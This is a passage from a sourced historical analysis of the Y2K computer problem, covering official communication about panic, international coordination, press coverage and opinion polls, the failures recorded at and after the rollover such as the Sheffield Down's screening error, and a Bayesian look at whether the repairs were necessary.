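Koskinen said that many thoughtful people wanted him to tell the public to prepare for two or three weeks without services. He refused, because he saw no evidence that the whole country needed to. He also feared that such advice could produce the shortages it was meant to guard against. He said that if 100 million Americans all did the same thing in one week, it would be a big economic problem even if every computer worked. Catherine Woteki, who oversaw food safety at the Agriculture Department, thought panic buying was probably a greater danger to food supplies than Y2K itself. She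 complained that when officials suggested keeping a few days' food, people took it as advice to hoard.

The Federal Reserve prepared for the same kind of reaction. In a Time/CNN poll, half of Americans said they planned to withdraw extra cash before the end of the year. Even a bank whose computers worked could run out of cash if enough customers did so. Government Executive reports that the Federal Reserve ordered an additional $50 billion in banknotes, equal to about a third of the currency then circulating inside the United States. That was roughly $180 per resident.

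Meyer thought the agencies had been too quiet, and asked why the president wasn't discussing Y2K on television. Officials replied that few people had wanted to know. The federal information centre received only 20 to 30 calls a month about Y2K through 1998, but a special telephone line took more than 100,000 calls in the first three months of 1999. About a tenth of the callers sounded very anxious or panicky, and about half were badly informed. Some refused to be reassured and accused the operators of covering up for the government.

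The Council therefore published a list of rumours with answers, such as that nuclear missiles would not launch by accident and pacemakers would not stop. Koskinen also announced that he would fly from Washington to New York on New Year's Eve to show that he trusted the air traffic system. Bennett described the difficulty as finding a balance between Paul Revere, who warned American rebels that British troops were coming, and Chicken Little, who told everyone that the sky was falling.

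Official statements became more confident as the repairs progressed. In November 1999 Clinton predicted "no major national breakdowns", the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. A few days earlier, Koskinen had told the House that the basic infrastructure was ready but that "not every system will be fixed", as quoted in International Information Programs' *Text* (1999). Koskinen's caution meant that a few small failures in January would not make the government look dishonest.

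According to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000), the Council also set up a monitoring centre, which operated around the clock from 30 December to 3 January with between 175 and 200 staff. They assumed that each industry was running normally, or "green". If reports of significant trouble came in, they would change the industry's rating to yellow or red. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had about 800 more people on duty, and emergency managers in all 50 states were also at work.

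### Britain's assessment of essential services

In Britain, Taskforce 2000 under Robin Guenier campaigned to make businesses aware of the problem, and the government later set up Action 2000 as its official Y2K body. Independent reviewers assessed essential services, which then received a colour rating. The best rating, blue, meant that no material disruption was likely.

Four days before the end of 1999, Action 2000 was confident that every essential service had reached blue (Pritchard, 1999, *Network*, The Independent). Its director of operations, Tony Stock, said the assessment covered services including electricity, water, fuel, the criminal justice system, supermarkets, banks and telephone companies.

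The British rating was easier for the public to use than the American percentage of systems that were ready. A household that knows whether its water will keep running doesn't need to know how many of the water company's computers are ready. Independent review also made the rating more believable than an industry's own survey. But a blue rating did not mean that nothing would fail, and it gave little information about smaller companies, which Pritchard expected to have more trouble.

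Action 2000, like Koskinen, worried about panic. Stock said his greatest concern was now human behaviour rather than the bug, because frightened people could cause temporary shortages and put pressure on the banks.

### Coordination between countries

No international body could make a country repair its computers. Clinton raised Y2K with other leaders at two summits in the spring of 1998 and found that several governments had only just begun to think about it. In January 1998, fewer than ten developing countries had a national Y2K programme.

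The United Nations held its first meeting of national Y2K coordinators in December 1998. About 120 countries sent delegates, and Koskinen later told Congress that probably half of them weren't sure why they were there. The second meeting, in June 1999, drew more than 170 countries. According to the Senate committee, nearly all of them had begun a serious national effort by then.

Between the two meetings, in February 1999, the International Y2K Cooperation Center opened in Washington under Bruce McConnell, with support from the UN and money from the World Bank. Its job was to help governments share information and experience, which was especially useful to countries that had started late. When the center published its final report, McConnell called Y2K "the first global challenge caused by information technology" (International Y2K Cooperation Center, 2000). The World Bank also gave grants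 directly. By mid-1999, 100 countries had applied for money to plan or carry out repairs, and 90 had received some. The United States contributed $12 million to the bank's Y2K fund.

Governments with more power to give orders did not necessarily do better. China and Russia both tried to direct repairs centrally, with little success. In April 1999 the city of St Petersburg banned the sale of software that could not handle the year 2000, but the ban was largely symbolic. A government could order a factory to correct its controllers, but the factory still needed money, skilled staff and some idea of which controllers used dates.

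The Senate committee admitted afterwards that it had struggled to find out how much other countries depended on computers and how prepared they were. It thought it might also have underestimated how much repair work they did in the last two months of 1999, when they could use methods and tools that others had already developed. Late official assessments of foreign countries were therefore probably too gloomy.

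The most dangerous uncertainty was about nuclear weapons. Internet Scout's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a summary of the Senate committee's report of early 1999, says the committee was particularly concerned about Russian nuclear power stations and missile systems. A wrong date might make a warning system go blank or show an attack that was not happening, though it would not make a missile launch itself. The United States and Russia therefore set up a temporary joint centre in Colorado for the rollover, where officers from both countries could monitor missile-warning information together.

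### Management lessons in the final reports

For its September 2000 report, GAO brought together 22 people from Congress, the administration and business, and collected federal agencies' written lessons. The main conclusion was that Y2K had been more a management problem than a technical one. Agencies made progress when their heads took charge instead of leaving the work to mid-level computer specialists. Outside reviewers found problems that staff had missed. GAO and OMB also helped by giving all the agencies the same guidance, so that they used the same terms and their progress was easier to compare.

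Some of the work remained useful after the rollover. Koskinen said that no federal agency had a complete inventory of its computer systems before Y2K. The Environmental Protection Agency and the housing department both told GAO that they valued their new inventories. Agencies also kept test procedures and contingency plans they could reuse.

The Senate committee drew similar conclusions but put more emphasis on cooperation with business. It wanted to keep the networks that Y2K had created and use them against hackers and other threats to infrastructure. It thought Congress was badly organised for this, since 15 agencies shared the money for protecting infrastructure and nine congressional committees oversaw them. By June 2000 a House subcommittee was considering a bill on sharing information about computer security, modelled in many respects on the disclosure act of 1998.

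These lessons are sensible, but the people who drew them were mostly assessing their own success. GAO stated that it had not checked whether the agencies' documents were valid, and it had no comparable group of agencies that had ignored the advice. The aviation agency provides better evidence, because GAO recorded its failings in January 1998, before anyone knew the outcome, and then recorded its improvement after the agency changed its management.

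None of this proves that the repairs were worth their cost. The Senate committee judged that they were, because the evidence available in 1998 and early 1999 had made doing less too risky. Horn offered what he considered independent proof at his subcommittee's last Y2K hearing, in January 2000. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports his argument that listed companies had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and that their boards would never have let them waste it. His comparison suggests that the government was no more extravagant than business. But companies and agencies had heard much the same warnings, so they could have made the same mistake.

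## Press coverage and public alarm in 1998 and 1999

Companies could test their own computers, but most other people had to judge the warnings from newspapers, television and books. Polls from the time suggest a milder reaction than the panic some later writers describe. Americans heard more about Y2K as 1999 went on, but fewer expected serious trouble. *Party Over, Oops, Out of Time*, a scholarly essay from after the attacks of September 2001, uses the phrase "Y2K panic".

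### Counting the coverage

Early in 1999, three sociologists in Oklahoma wondered whether fear of computer failures and excitement about the new millennium might together set off a panic, or violence by an extreme religious group. Ford, Steward and Bacus (2003), in *Millennium Madness! Y2K?*, followed the coverage for the whole year in the New York Times, the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times, two Oklahoma newspapers and two news magazines. They looked for words such as "Y2K", "millennium", "cult" and "Armageddon", and sorted the articles mainly by the words in their headlines. The five newspapers produced 974 articles:

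| Main theme | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Y2K or "year 2000" | 669 | 69% |
| The millennium | 136 | 14% |
| Several themes at once | 110 | 11% |
| Apocalypse, cults or religious movements | 41 | 4% |
| Other | 18 | 2% |

Most of the Y2K articles were about how well local, state and federal bodies had prepared. A few were alarming, such as some about the armed forces or foreign countries. The Chicago Tribune printed the most articles, yet about half of its issues that year had no relevant article. At the New York Times, about two-thirds of issues had none. Ford and colleagues concluded that all seven publications had shown restraint.

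Their count only partly supports this. They sorted articles by subject, not tone, so a frightening report on power cuts and a dull one on payroll software would both have gone under Y2K. Some of the 110 articles with several themes may also have mentioned the apocalypse. If all of them did, the apocalyptic share would rise from 4 per cent to about 15.

The study also left out broadcasting and video, which could be more dramatic. The American radio programme On the Media later replayed a narration in which Leonard Nimoy, who played Spock in Star Trek, warned that at midnight "elevators may stop, heat may vanish". *Public response to Y2K* (2003), a chapter in a book on how societies react to risk, describes press predictions ranging from a day or two of trouble at the bank to major failures of electricity, telephones, financial markets and food distribution.

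The number of articles rose slightly in March and April, fell back in May, and stayed below the January level from June to October. It then climbed steeply to a peak in December. Ford and his colleagues had expected the number to grow month by month. The most alarming articles appeared in the spring.

British officials thought the press had made people too anxious. In the second half of 1998, The Independent reported that ministers had already spent millions of pounds on raising awareness and now planned television advertisements, posters and leaflets to calm the public. A government source blamed scare stories in the media. But two out of five businesses had still done nothing about the problem, so ministers faced the same dilemma as Clinton. *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), the UK government's review of its Y2K work, recommended contacting journalists early, rebutting errors quickly,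 and using paid advertising to reach people directly.

### What Americans told pollsters

The best record of public opinion is a series of five surveys that the polling company Gallup carried out for USA Today and the National Science Foundation. Gallup (1999) published the complete series two weeks before the rollover:

| Share of American adults who | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
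|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| had heard a great deal about Y2K | 39% | 56% | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| expected major problems | 34% | 21% | 11% | 12% | 7% |
| expected major problems for themselves | 14% | 9% | 7% | 3% | 3% |
| would stockpile food and water | 26% | 39% | 36% | 40% | 42% |
| would withdraw a large amount of cash | 31% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| would withdraw all their money | 16% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 6% |
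| would avoid flying | 47% | 54% | 43% | 55% | 51% |

Worry may have begun falling earlier than this. In June 1998, 48 per cent of respondents in Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected In Face Of Possible Year 2000 Computer* (1998) expected major problems, and 20 per cent expected them in their own lives. The poll offered only "major" and "minor" as answers, so people who expected no problems had to say so unprompted, and the figures are not strictly comparable with later ones.

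Utne Reader's *Poll* quotes an Associated Press survey from July 1999 in which 11 per cent predicted major problems, the same share as Gallup found in August. By December the Associated Press figure had fallen to 5 per cent.

Public worry did not track the volume of coverage. Between August and November, newspapers printed many more articles, but the share of people who expected major problems hardly changed. In December, when coverage peaked, that share fell to 7 per cent. The alarming articles of the spring did not reverse the decline either.

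A likely explanation is that much of the later news was reassuring. An article about a bank that has finished its tests is Y2K coverage, but it gives readers a reason to worry less. In August, Gallup found widespread confidence in the preparations of government and large companies, and most people expected any problems to be minor and last a few days or weeks at most. This does not prove that the news calmed people, since Gallup did not ask the same individuals each time or record what they had read.

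More people planned to stockpile food even as fewer expected trouble, which is harder to explain. They may have seen it as a cheap precaution that would leave them with food they could still use if nothing happened, especially since officials were recommending a few days' supplies.

The level of alarm in polls also depended heavily on the question. On 28 December 1999, Gallup asked how likely major problems were in the United States instead of whether they would happen. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports that 7 per cent answered "very likely" and another 30 per cent "somewhat likely". A newspaper could therefore have reported from this poll that either 7 or 37 per cent of Americans feared major problems. By comparison, 70 per cent thought major problems were likely in other countries, and 61 per cent thought a terrorist attack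 was likely in the United States over the New Year.

Questions about particular services also produced higher figures. In mid-December, 34 per cent thought banking or accounting systems were likely to fail, 27 per cent thought so of air traffic control, and 15 per cent of nuclear power or defence systems. Someone who expected a mistake on a bank statement could reasonably have said banking systems were likely to fail and still called the problem minor. It is less clear what people who expected nuclear systems to fail had in mind.

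Some researchers thought the public was not worried enough. *Rejection of crisis information* (2009) reports a survey in a southern American state two months before the rollover. It found people relatively apathetic, although the media had presented Y2K for more than a year as a possible cause of water and food shortages. The researchers attributed this apathy partly to the complexity of the subject and to uncertainty about what would happen.

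### What the best-known forecasters predicted

It is easy to run the warnings together now, but they came from people with different kinds of knowledge, and they predicted different things.

Engineers mostly forecast failures inside organisations, such as rejected orders, wrong payments and stopped production lines. Despite its title, de Jager's "Doomsday 2000" was a warning of this kind. By the end of 1999 some newspapers took a similar view. According to the Californian broadcaster KQED, a New York Times editorial of 30 December predicted disruption but no catastrophe. It warned of "potential stoppages and delays" at local schools, hospitals, nursing homes, transit systems and smaller businesses, and noted the lack of preparation in Russia and China.

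Economists who predicted a recession also had to assume that many separate failures would add up to a loss large enough to shrink the economy. The most prominent of them was Edward Yardeni, the chief economist of Deutsche Bank's American securities business, who put the chance of a global recession at 70 per cent. *Y2K; or, Remembering one of the Great IT Panics*, a 1999 column by the British commentator Woudhuysen, describes part of Yardeni's reasoning. He thought Y2K could disrupt the oil industry, which belonged to a worldwide system of manufacturers that kept little stock, and so cause another energy crisis like that of 1973-74.

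Yardeni's forecast of a 70 per cent chance of recession left a 30 per cent chance of none, so one good year could make his figure look less plausible but could not prove it wrong. Most of the public never shared his view. In December 1998, 29 per cent of Gallup's respondents expected serious economic problems or a complete breakdown, and a year later only 9 per cent did.

Gary North, an American Christian writer and survivalist with a widely read Y2K website, predicted that banks and power grids would collapse and bring modern society down with them. Hundreds of books gave readers advice such as leaving their jobs, moving to the country and storing food, according to the technology news site Slashdot's summary of a retrospective in the magazine Fast Company. The cover of one read "the illusion of social stability is about to be shattered". Religious interest in the date also helped keep attention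 on such ideas. Newsweek's cover story on 1 November 1999 was about the Bible's account of the end of the world.

These books could all be right only if many computers failed, the failures lasted, the manual backups also failed, and staff could not restart the equipment. Brown and Campbell's findings on power stations showed well before midnight that this chain of events was improbable.

Edward Yourdon, a well-known software consultant, wrote the best-seller "Time Bomb 2000" with his daughter Jennifer. The book discusses how a household might cope if services such as electricity, banking or food deliveries failed for a few days, a month, a year or even ten years. These were scenarios to plan for, but a reader could easily take the longest ones as predictions. Yourdon's experience was relevant to judging whether companies would finish their repairs on time, but much less useful for estimating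 how long a town would be without food if they didn't.

Utne Reader reported that Yourdon asked journalists at a conference for them in New York to be more sceptical of what companies and officials claimed about their readiness. This was sensible advice, because industries were largely assessing themselves. It also made his own warnings harder to disprove, since people who distrusted every official report had little other evidence that the repairs were going well.

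### Doubters in print before the rollover

Some writers published articles in 1998 and 1999 that were sceptical of the danger. The Australian economist Quiggin (2005), in *Y2K scare*, names himself and the columnist Stewart Fist among them. The 2005 article argues that the spending was largely wasted. Quiggin had an interest in being right by then, but he had expressed his doubts before anyone knew the outcome.

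Woudhuysen treated the subject as a joke. "It's a wonderful thing, panic," he wrote, and he mocked Yardeni and the environmental campaigners who wanted the American and Russian presidents to stand down their nuclear missiles over the New Year. The campaigners were a poor target, because they were worried about false data in early-warning systems, the same danger that led to the joint centre in Colorado.

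Other sceptics looked at particular equipment. Fallows explained in The New York Review of Books that video recorders, alarm clocks and coffee makers would keep working because they had no way to determine the real date, which was why so many of them flashed "12:00". The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson had found little in his university's systems that would have done serious harm, and thought small British businesses were acting quite rationally by doing nothing.

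These writers doubted different things. Fallows's point about household appliances did not rule out serious trouble in banks or factories. Anderson thought the remaining risks to Britain were minor, which did not imply that there had never been a fault to repair.

Many Americans had also judged the warnings before the rollover provided any new evidence. On 28 December 1999, 59 per cent told Gallup that the warnings had been a necessary precaution, while 38 per cent called them an unnecessary overreaction.

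### What households did

Surveys measured people's plans much better than they measured what people did, and the plans people reported depended on how Gallup asked about them. In December 1999 its interviewers read a list of precautions to half of the sample, and 42 per cent said they had stored food and water or would do so. When the other half were asked to name their own precautions, only 20 per cent mentioned food and 20 per cent water, and 51 per cent said they planned nothing.

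Answers about cash varied just as much. Half of the people in the Time/CNN poll planned to take out "extra" cash, but only 21 per cent of Gallup's respondents planned to withdraw "a large amount", and 6 per cent planned to empty their accounts. Extra cash might mean 50 dollars, which a careful person might take out before any long holiday. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, reported a poll in which 82 per cent of customers expected to bank as usual and 76 per cent didn't expect their own bank to have many problems.

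The Los Angeles Times' *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (1999) describes a survey of 515 people in the Chicago area, of whom 40 per cent planned to store bottled water, 34 per cent planned to store food, and 36 per cent planned to withdraw extra cash. A substantial share expected no computer problems but wanted supplies in case other people emptied the supermarkets, the kind of shortage that Koskinen feared.

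Travel provides some evidence of what people actually did. About half of Americans said they would avoid flying, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights over the New Year because of low demand, according to KQED. But many of those who said they would avoid flying probably hadn't planned to fly anyway. Only 1 per cent mentioned air travel to Gallup's interviewers unprompted. Some passengers may also have stayed at home to celebrate.

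Many years later, the pollster YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over how they had prepared. Only 9 per cent remembered withdrawing cash and 7 per cent stockpiling supplies, while 18 per cent had updated their computer and 25 per cent had read up on the problem. These shares are far below the shares who had planned such steps in December 1999. Some people may have forgotten buying extra water or been unwilling to admit to stockpiling once nothing had happened, and the youngest respondents had been children at the time. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that many people did not carry out their plans. Just before the New Year, only 11 per cent had told Gallup they were very likely to change their behaviour or take special precautions, and another 25 per cent had said they were somewhat likely to.

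A few people rearranged their lives over the bug. In 1998 there were already reports of Americans building bunkers, storing food and arming themselves. In BBC News' *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, Gwynneth Flower, the former managing director of Action 2000, remembered "a few eccentrics" in Britain. One woman expected Armageddon and moved almost her whole family to a remote house in Scotland, where the only water came from a well at the bottom of the garden.

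## What failed at the rollover and afterwards

The year changed at a different moment in each time zone, so the monitoring centre in Washington could see what happened in other countries first. Midnight reached New Zealand at 6 a.m. Washington time on 31 December, Japan at 10 a.m., Moscow at 4 p.m. and London at 7 p.m. If power grids had been going to collapse everywhere, Americans would have had up to 18 hours' notice.

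### The night of 31 December

The first reports were mostly of small faults. According to Thomas, an automated radio station in New Zealand kept repeating the 11 p.m. news hour because it treated 99 as more recent than 00. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem lists failed computers in New Zealand ambulances, a police computer outage there and minor power cuts in two towns.

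Four hours later, midnight reached Japan, where several nuclear plants reported faults in monitoring equipment, and South Korea, where about 900 families lost their heating. In Egypt three dialysis machines stopped, but staff soon had them working again. The Kremlin press office could not send e-mail.

Systems that ran on Greenwich Mean Time changed date at 7 p.m. Washington time, wherever they were. One that processed intelligence from American spy satellites failed. At midnight on the American east coast, systems that warn of sudden wind changes near the runway showed an error message at several airports. Technicians restarted them, and all were working again in a little over two hours.

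Some faults appeared only when a program next checked the date. At British airfields, the equipment that reports runway visibility ran a routine check at 4 a.m., detected that its date differed from the master computer's, and shut down. The weather was fine and nobody was flying at the time.

Koskinen gave the press regular briefings on reports like these. But the Washington centre was better at detecting power cuts than accounting errors. Apart from the police, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, most organisations that supplied it with information did not normally report incidents as they happened.

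### The most serious failures and how long they lasted

The satellite failure was probably the most serious of the night. The fault was in a ground station that processed the satellites' data, not in the satellites. Thomas writes that the Pentagon could process nothing for two and a half hours, and then received only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days. He blames a faulty Y2K repair for the outage, and the workaround for the reduced data that followed. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, a retrospective from a year later, says that a satellite "was knocked out for a few days", which treats the outage and the period of reduced data as one.

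Most of the recorded Japanese nuclear faults were in equipment that monitored conditions or handled data. At the Shika plant, the fault was in a system that monitored and reported the weather. Tokyo Electric Power had trouble with systems for storing and processing data, and another company with a system for sending data in an emergency. The Senate committee also mentions control rods, which regulate a reactor's power, but too briefly to show whether the fault affected the rods or only the record of their positions. In its summary, the committee describes the problems at one unnamed nuclear plant abroad as unrelated to safety.

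Thomas compiled his list of failures from other people's reports, and it includes 15 reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The Senate committee's list does not support this claim. It includes seven American plants with minor faults in non-safety systems, two Spanish stations with problems in non-critical computers, and a Ukrainian plant that lost 45 per cent of its output. The 15 may have started as a count of plants that reported any fault.

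In Britain, the worst disruption to shops came before the rollover. On Wednesday 29 December, the card terminals that looked four working days ahead, made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC, were rejecting valid cards. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales and threatened to sue. The figure came from retailers who wanted compensation, but the Senate committee's list confirms that the terminals failed.

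People name the Gambia more often than any other country as having had serious trouble. Keith Rankin (2000), in the New Zealand column *Y2K: the Benefits exceeded the Costs*, wrote that it "did have major problems on the night", but gave no details. The Senate committee lists unspecified power cuts in the Gambia and failures in the country's air and sea transport, customs, tax and treasury systems. The committee does not say how long any of them lasted, and it could not establish that Y2K had caused every incident on its list.

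For some other failures, there is a record of the delay:

| Failure | How long it lasted |
|---|---|
| All computer systems at the chocolate company Godiva, including tills in its New York shop | Up to 3 hours |
| Electronic transfer of $50 million in Medicare payments | 1 day |
| Transfer of $700,000 in tax payments through the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago | 1 day |
| Communication between two Sudanese banks | 2 days |
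| Police breath-testing instruments in Hong Kong | Up to 10 days |
| Seven of the eight servers that the Navajo Nation police used to dispatch officers | Until 19 January |
| Utility bills for 20,000 customers in Manatee County, Florida | About a month |

People could often work by hand in the meantime. The Navajo police did so for almost three weeks, and members of the Islamabad stock exchange wrote down their trades when the computers showed the year as 1900.

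Many of the other recorded failures were wrong dates or absurd sums. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, or $2.50 a day, for keeping a film for 100 years. The French weather service's maps gave New Year's Day as 01/01/19100. That error usually occurred because a program counted years from 1900, reached 100, and put "19" in front. These faults did little harm because anyone could see them.

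Replacing a system in a hurry could do more damage than a wrong date. Thomas describes an Australian utility company whose new system left it unable to collect direct debits, send accurate bills or monitor its finances. The company ran out of money, the state government had to rescue it, and its directors lost their jobs. He counts this as a consequence of Y2K because the deadline led organisations to install replacements hastily, though the fault itself may have had nothing to do with dates.

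### The Sheffield screening error

The best-documented harm came from a program that kept running. The immunology department of the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield, England, tested blood samples from pregnant women at nine hospitals. It used software called PathLAN to estimate each woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. In *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*, a University of Glasgow thesis, Chozos reconstructs what went wrong from the official inquiry's report.

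The estimate began with the risk for a woman of the mother's age on her due date, because Down's syndrome is more common in babies of older mothers. The program then adjusted this risk with a likelihood ratio based on substances in her blood. If the final risk was above a cut-off, which most centres set between 1 in 200 and 1 in 300, doctors offered amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the foetus. Amniocentesis could give a definite diagnosis, but doctors did not offer it to everyone because about 1 in 200 procedures caused a miscarriage.

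From January 2000 the program got the mother's age wrong. Subtracting two-digit years would have given a 37-year-old an age of -63, but the program evidently used some other value, because it did not crash or print an absurd result. When a member of the laboratory staff later corrected two women's dates of birth, one by a couple of years, their calculated risks did not change. This suggests that the program was no longer using the date of birth properly and was perhaps substituting a fixed age.

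Women tested after about mid-July 1999 were due to give birth in 2000, but the errors did not begin until January 2000. The faulty subtraction therefore probably used the date of the test rather than the due date.

In an invented example, a woman's age gives her a starting risk of 1 in 250, and her blood results double it to 1 in 125. Her risk is above the cut-off, so the hospital offers her amniocentesis. If the program mistakenly starts from a younger woman's risk of 1 in 1,000, the same blood results give 1 in 500, and the hospital tells her that her risk is low.

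Staff at other hospitals noticed the problem long before the laboratory did. In mid-January a senior nurse at one of them telephoned to say that too few high-risk results were coming back. She soon found that the laboratory had put an older woman in the low-risk group, although the woman's age alone should have made her high-risk. The laboratory officer who took her call asked the colleague who had tested the software for Y2K. The colleague said everything was fine, and nobody entered the complaint in the book for abnormal results. The nurse began to monitor the results herself and complained again at the end of January, without success.

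A midwife at another hospital telephoned with the same complaint in late April and early May, then put it in writing. By coincidence, staff at the Northern General asked for the two corrections to dates of birth on 17 May. When these made no difference, the laboratory finally had clear evidence of a software fault, but absences and missed messages delayed the repair for several more days. On 24 May one of the program's original developers logged in and took 37 minutes to find and correct the error.

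The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that the inquiry attributed the delay to the staff's overconfidence in their processes and software after years of success. The staff put the odd results down to a different mix of women being screened.

About 4,000 women had taken the test during those months. Chozos reports that 158 of them were wrongly told they were at low risk. The Independent gave the number as 154 in its first report of the error, *Down's test anguish for 154 women after error*, and as 150 in its article on the inquiry. Chozos counts two births of children with Down's syndrome, while The Independent counts four. Both say that two women had late abortions.

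The software did not cause Down's syndrome, and most women with a high-risk result have an unaffected baby. These women lost the chance to have a diagnostic test at the usual time. They were between 18 and 35 weeks pregnant when the hospital told them about the mistake.

Thomas gives a different account of the discovery, in which a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The dates make this very unlikely, because a woman tested at 16 weeks in early January would have been due around 20 June, almost a month after the repair.

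### Why the official counts are incomplete

Nobody has an exact worldwide total of failures. The Senate committee knew of "hundreds" of computer problems by the end of February 2000 and judged that none had caused serious disruption. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) received reports from 159 countries before and after the rollover. The summary of its final report also mentions only minor problems and gives no overall number. It adds that many more problems probably never became public because organisations quickly solved them or found a temporary fix.

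Firms and governments had no reason to announce a fault they could repair quietly. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes Senator Bennett saying that many people overseas were "simply embarrassed about their Y2K problems and didn't talk about it". Thirty-two countries, including Britain, reported no incidents on the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had described many in those countries. When the Senate committee pointed this out at the end of February, the Sheffield laboratory had been sending out wrong results for eight weeks.

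Silent errors like Sheffield's could not be counted until somebody recognised them. Other errors would appear only when a company ran its quarterly or annual accounts. Gartner expected failures to peak in mid-2000 and some to continue into 2003, but both official bodies closed around the beginning of March.

Surveys suggest that the official lists missed many failures. The Senate committee cites British surveys in which about 5 per cent of private firms had computer failures, and it reports malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France. Either share implies thousands of firms. Most of their problems were probably minor. Robin Guenier (2000), in *Y2K aftermath*, wrote that many business systems had failed but the effects were "isolated and undramatic". Small companies could write invoices by hand while they repaired the program. Guenier had campaigned for the repairs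 as head of Taskforce 2000, so he had little reason to play down the failures.

The Senate committee's list also includes events that were not date failures, such as the bankruptcy of a department store chain, caused partly by the cost of its Y2K work, and the one-day closure of a Philippine bank to prevent a run on its cash. South Korea appears twice under different names, with the same loss of heating reported each time. Telephone trouble at midnight was also easy to mistake for a date failure, since The Irish Times attributes some of it to people ringing each other to celebrate. The list is therefore good evidence of the kinds of fault that occurred, but counting its entries would not give a useful total.

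### Date failures after January 2000

Programs with the wrong leap-year rule could fail on 29 February 2000. According to press reports, about 4,000 card terminals in New Zealand could not verify transactions properly, and a baggage system at Reagan National Airport in Washington did not recognise the date, so passengers had to queue inside the terminal. On 31 December 2000, the 366th day of the year, some new Norwegian trains would not start. Engineers got them running by setting the trains' clocks back a month.

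In January 2010, about 30 million German bank cards stopped working properly because software on their chips, made by Gemalto, could not handle the new year. This was a new date fault rather than an expired Y2K repair. The banks avoided replacing all the cards by changing the settings of cash machines and shop terminals.

In Australia the same week, the date on some payment terminals jumped from 2009 to 2016. Their software probably mixed up two common ways of storing a number. The two are identical from 0 to 9, but the pattern that means 10 in one means 16 in the other, so the software would have worked from 2000 to 2009.

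Windowing, the repair that uses a cut-off to choose the century, was expected to cause failures in 2020, when programs with a cut-off of 20 would read the year as 1920. The Senate committee had warned of this in 2000. When 2020 came, the press blamed windowing for several faults, including one that stopped New York City's parking meters from accepting cards, but the meters' supplier attributed that fault to a security setting that expired on 1 January. A fault in Splunk's log-analysis software was closer to windowing. The software recognised two-digit years only up to 19, and the company issued a correction before 2020. Companies had as little reason to publicise an expired repair in 2020 as to report a fault in 2000, so there may have been many more cases.

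### How repaired systems performed

The great majority of repaired systems seem to have worked, since the services that depended on them kept running. Nobody can calculate a failure rate, because organisations did not report how many systems they repaired or how many of those failed.

Several of the worst failures were in systems that people had already worked on. The Pentagon's repair caused the satellite outage, and the late bills in Manatee County followed changes intended to fix Y2K. The telephone company Ameritech had to reprint part of the Milwaukee directory after its corrected software filled the government listings with errors. In Sheffield, a successful Y2K test gave the laboratory a reason to dismiss the first complaints.

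Other cases allow a comparison between repaired and unrepaired copies of the same product. Shops that had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash payment software charged customers repeatedly for a single purchase, in some cases once a day until they installed it. In Kazakhstan, lifts and air conditioning in government buildings failed because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to all its accounts for the same reason. In each case the fault was real and a correction was available, but the systems were fairly small and their owners could fix them after they failed.

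## Would unrepaired systems have failed seriously?

The shops and lifts that missed a supplier's upgrade show that unrepaired systems could fail, but not that larger systems would have failed badly, which is what people usually dispute when they call Y2K "overhyped". They use the word for three separate claims: that important systems would have kept working without repairs, that organisations spent more than they needed to, and that some organisations would have saved money by waiting and fixing systems only when they failed. Someone can accept one and reject the others. For example, a bank's accounts might have collapsed in January 2000 without repairs, even though the bank wasted money checking its microwave ovens.

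### How much a quiet night should change anyone's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little the uneventful rollover proves by itself. All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose that before midnight someone gives a 50 per cent chance that the threat was real, meaning that important systems would have failed seriously if left alone, and a 50 per cent chance that it was exaggerated. If the threat was real and people had repaired their systems, a quiet night has a probability of 0.9, because the repairs might have missed something. If the threat was exaggerated, a quiet night has a probability of 0.99. After a quiet night, the probability that the threat was real is:

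(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.45 / 0.945 ≈ 0.48

Belief falls only from 50 per cent to about 48 per cent, because both theories predicted almost the same outcome that night.

Now suppose that nobody had repaired anything. If the threat was real, a quiet night has a probability of only 0.1, and the calculation becomes:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.05 / 0.545 ≈ 0.09

Belief falls to about 9 per cent. This is why sceptics pay so much attention to countries and firms that did little about Y2K. The good fortune of those countries and firms is strong evidence only if they really left their systems unrepaired and those systems resembled the ones that others repaired.

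### The sceptical case

The fullest version of this argument is Quiggin's *The Y2K scare* (2005). He accepted that the repair work had prevented some relatively minor problems. Before 2000, he would have repaired the few systems that had to work continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation system, and he would have fixed nearly everything else when it failed.

Italy was Quiggin's main example. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and later that year the body's head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italians repaired only critical systems, and most campaigners thought even those repairs inadequate. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that in September 1999 the Senate committee named Italy, China and Russia among the countries where it feared breakdowns. In November, Britain's Taskforce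 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Yet Italy had no serious trouble, and Quiggin writes that small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened in January with few or no problems.

He also argued that designers had good reason to avoid devices that needed the right date to work, because such a device would fail whenever somebody changed its battery. Where a failure would be dangerous, he said, engineers already used independent backups or equipment that failed safely, like a level-crossing barrier that drops when it loses power.

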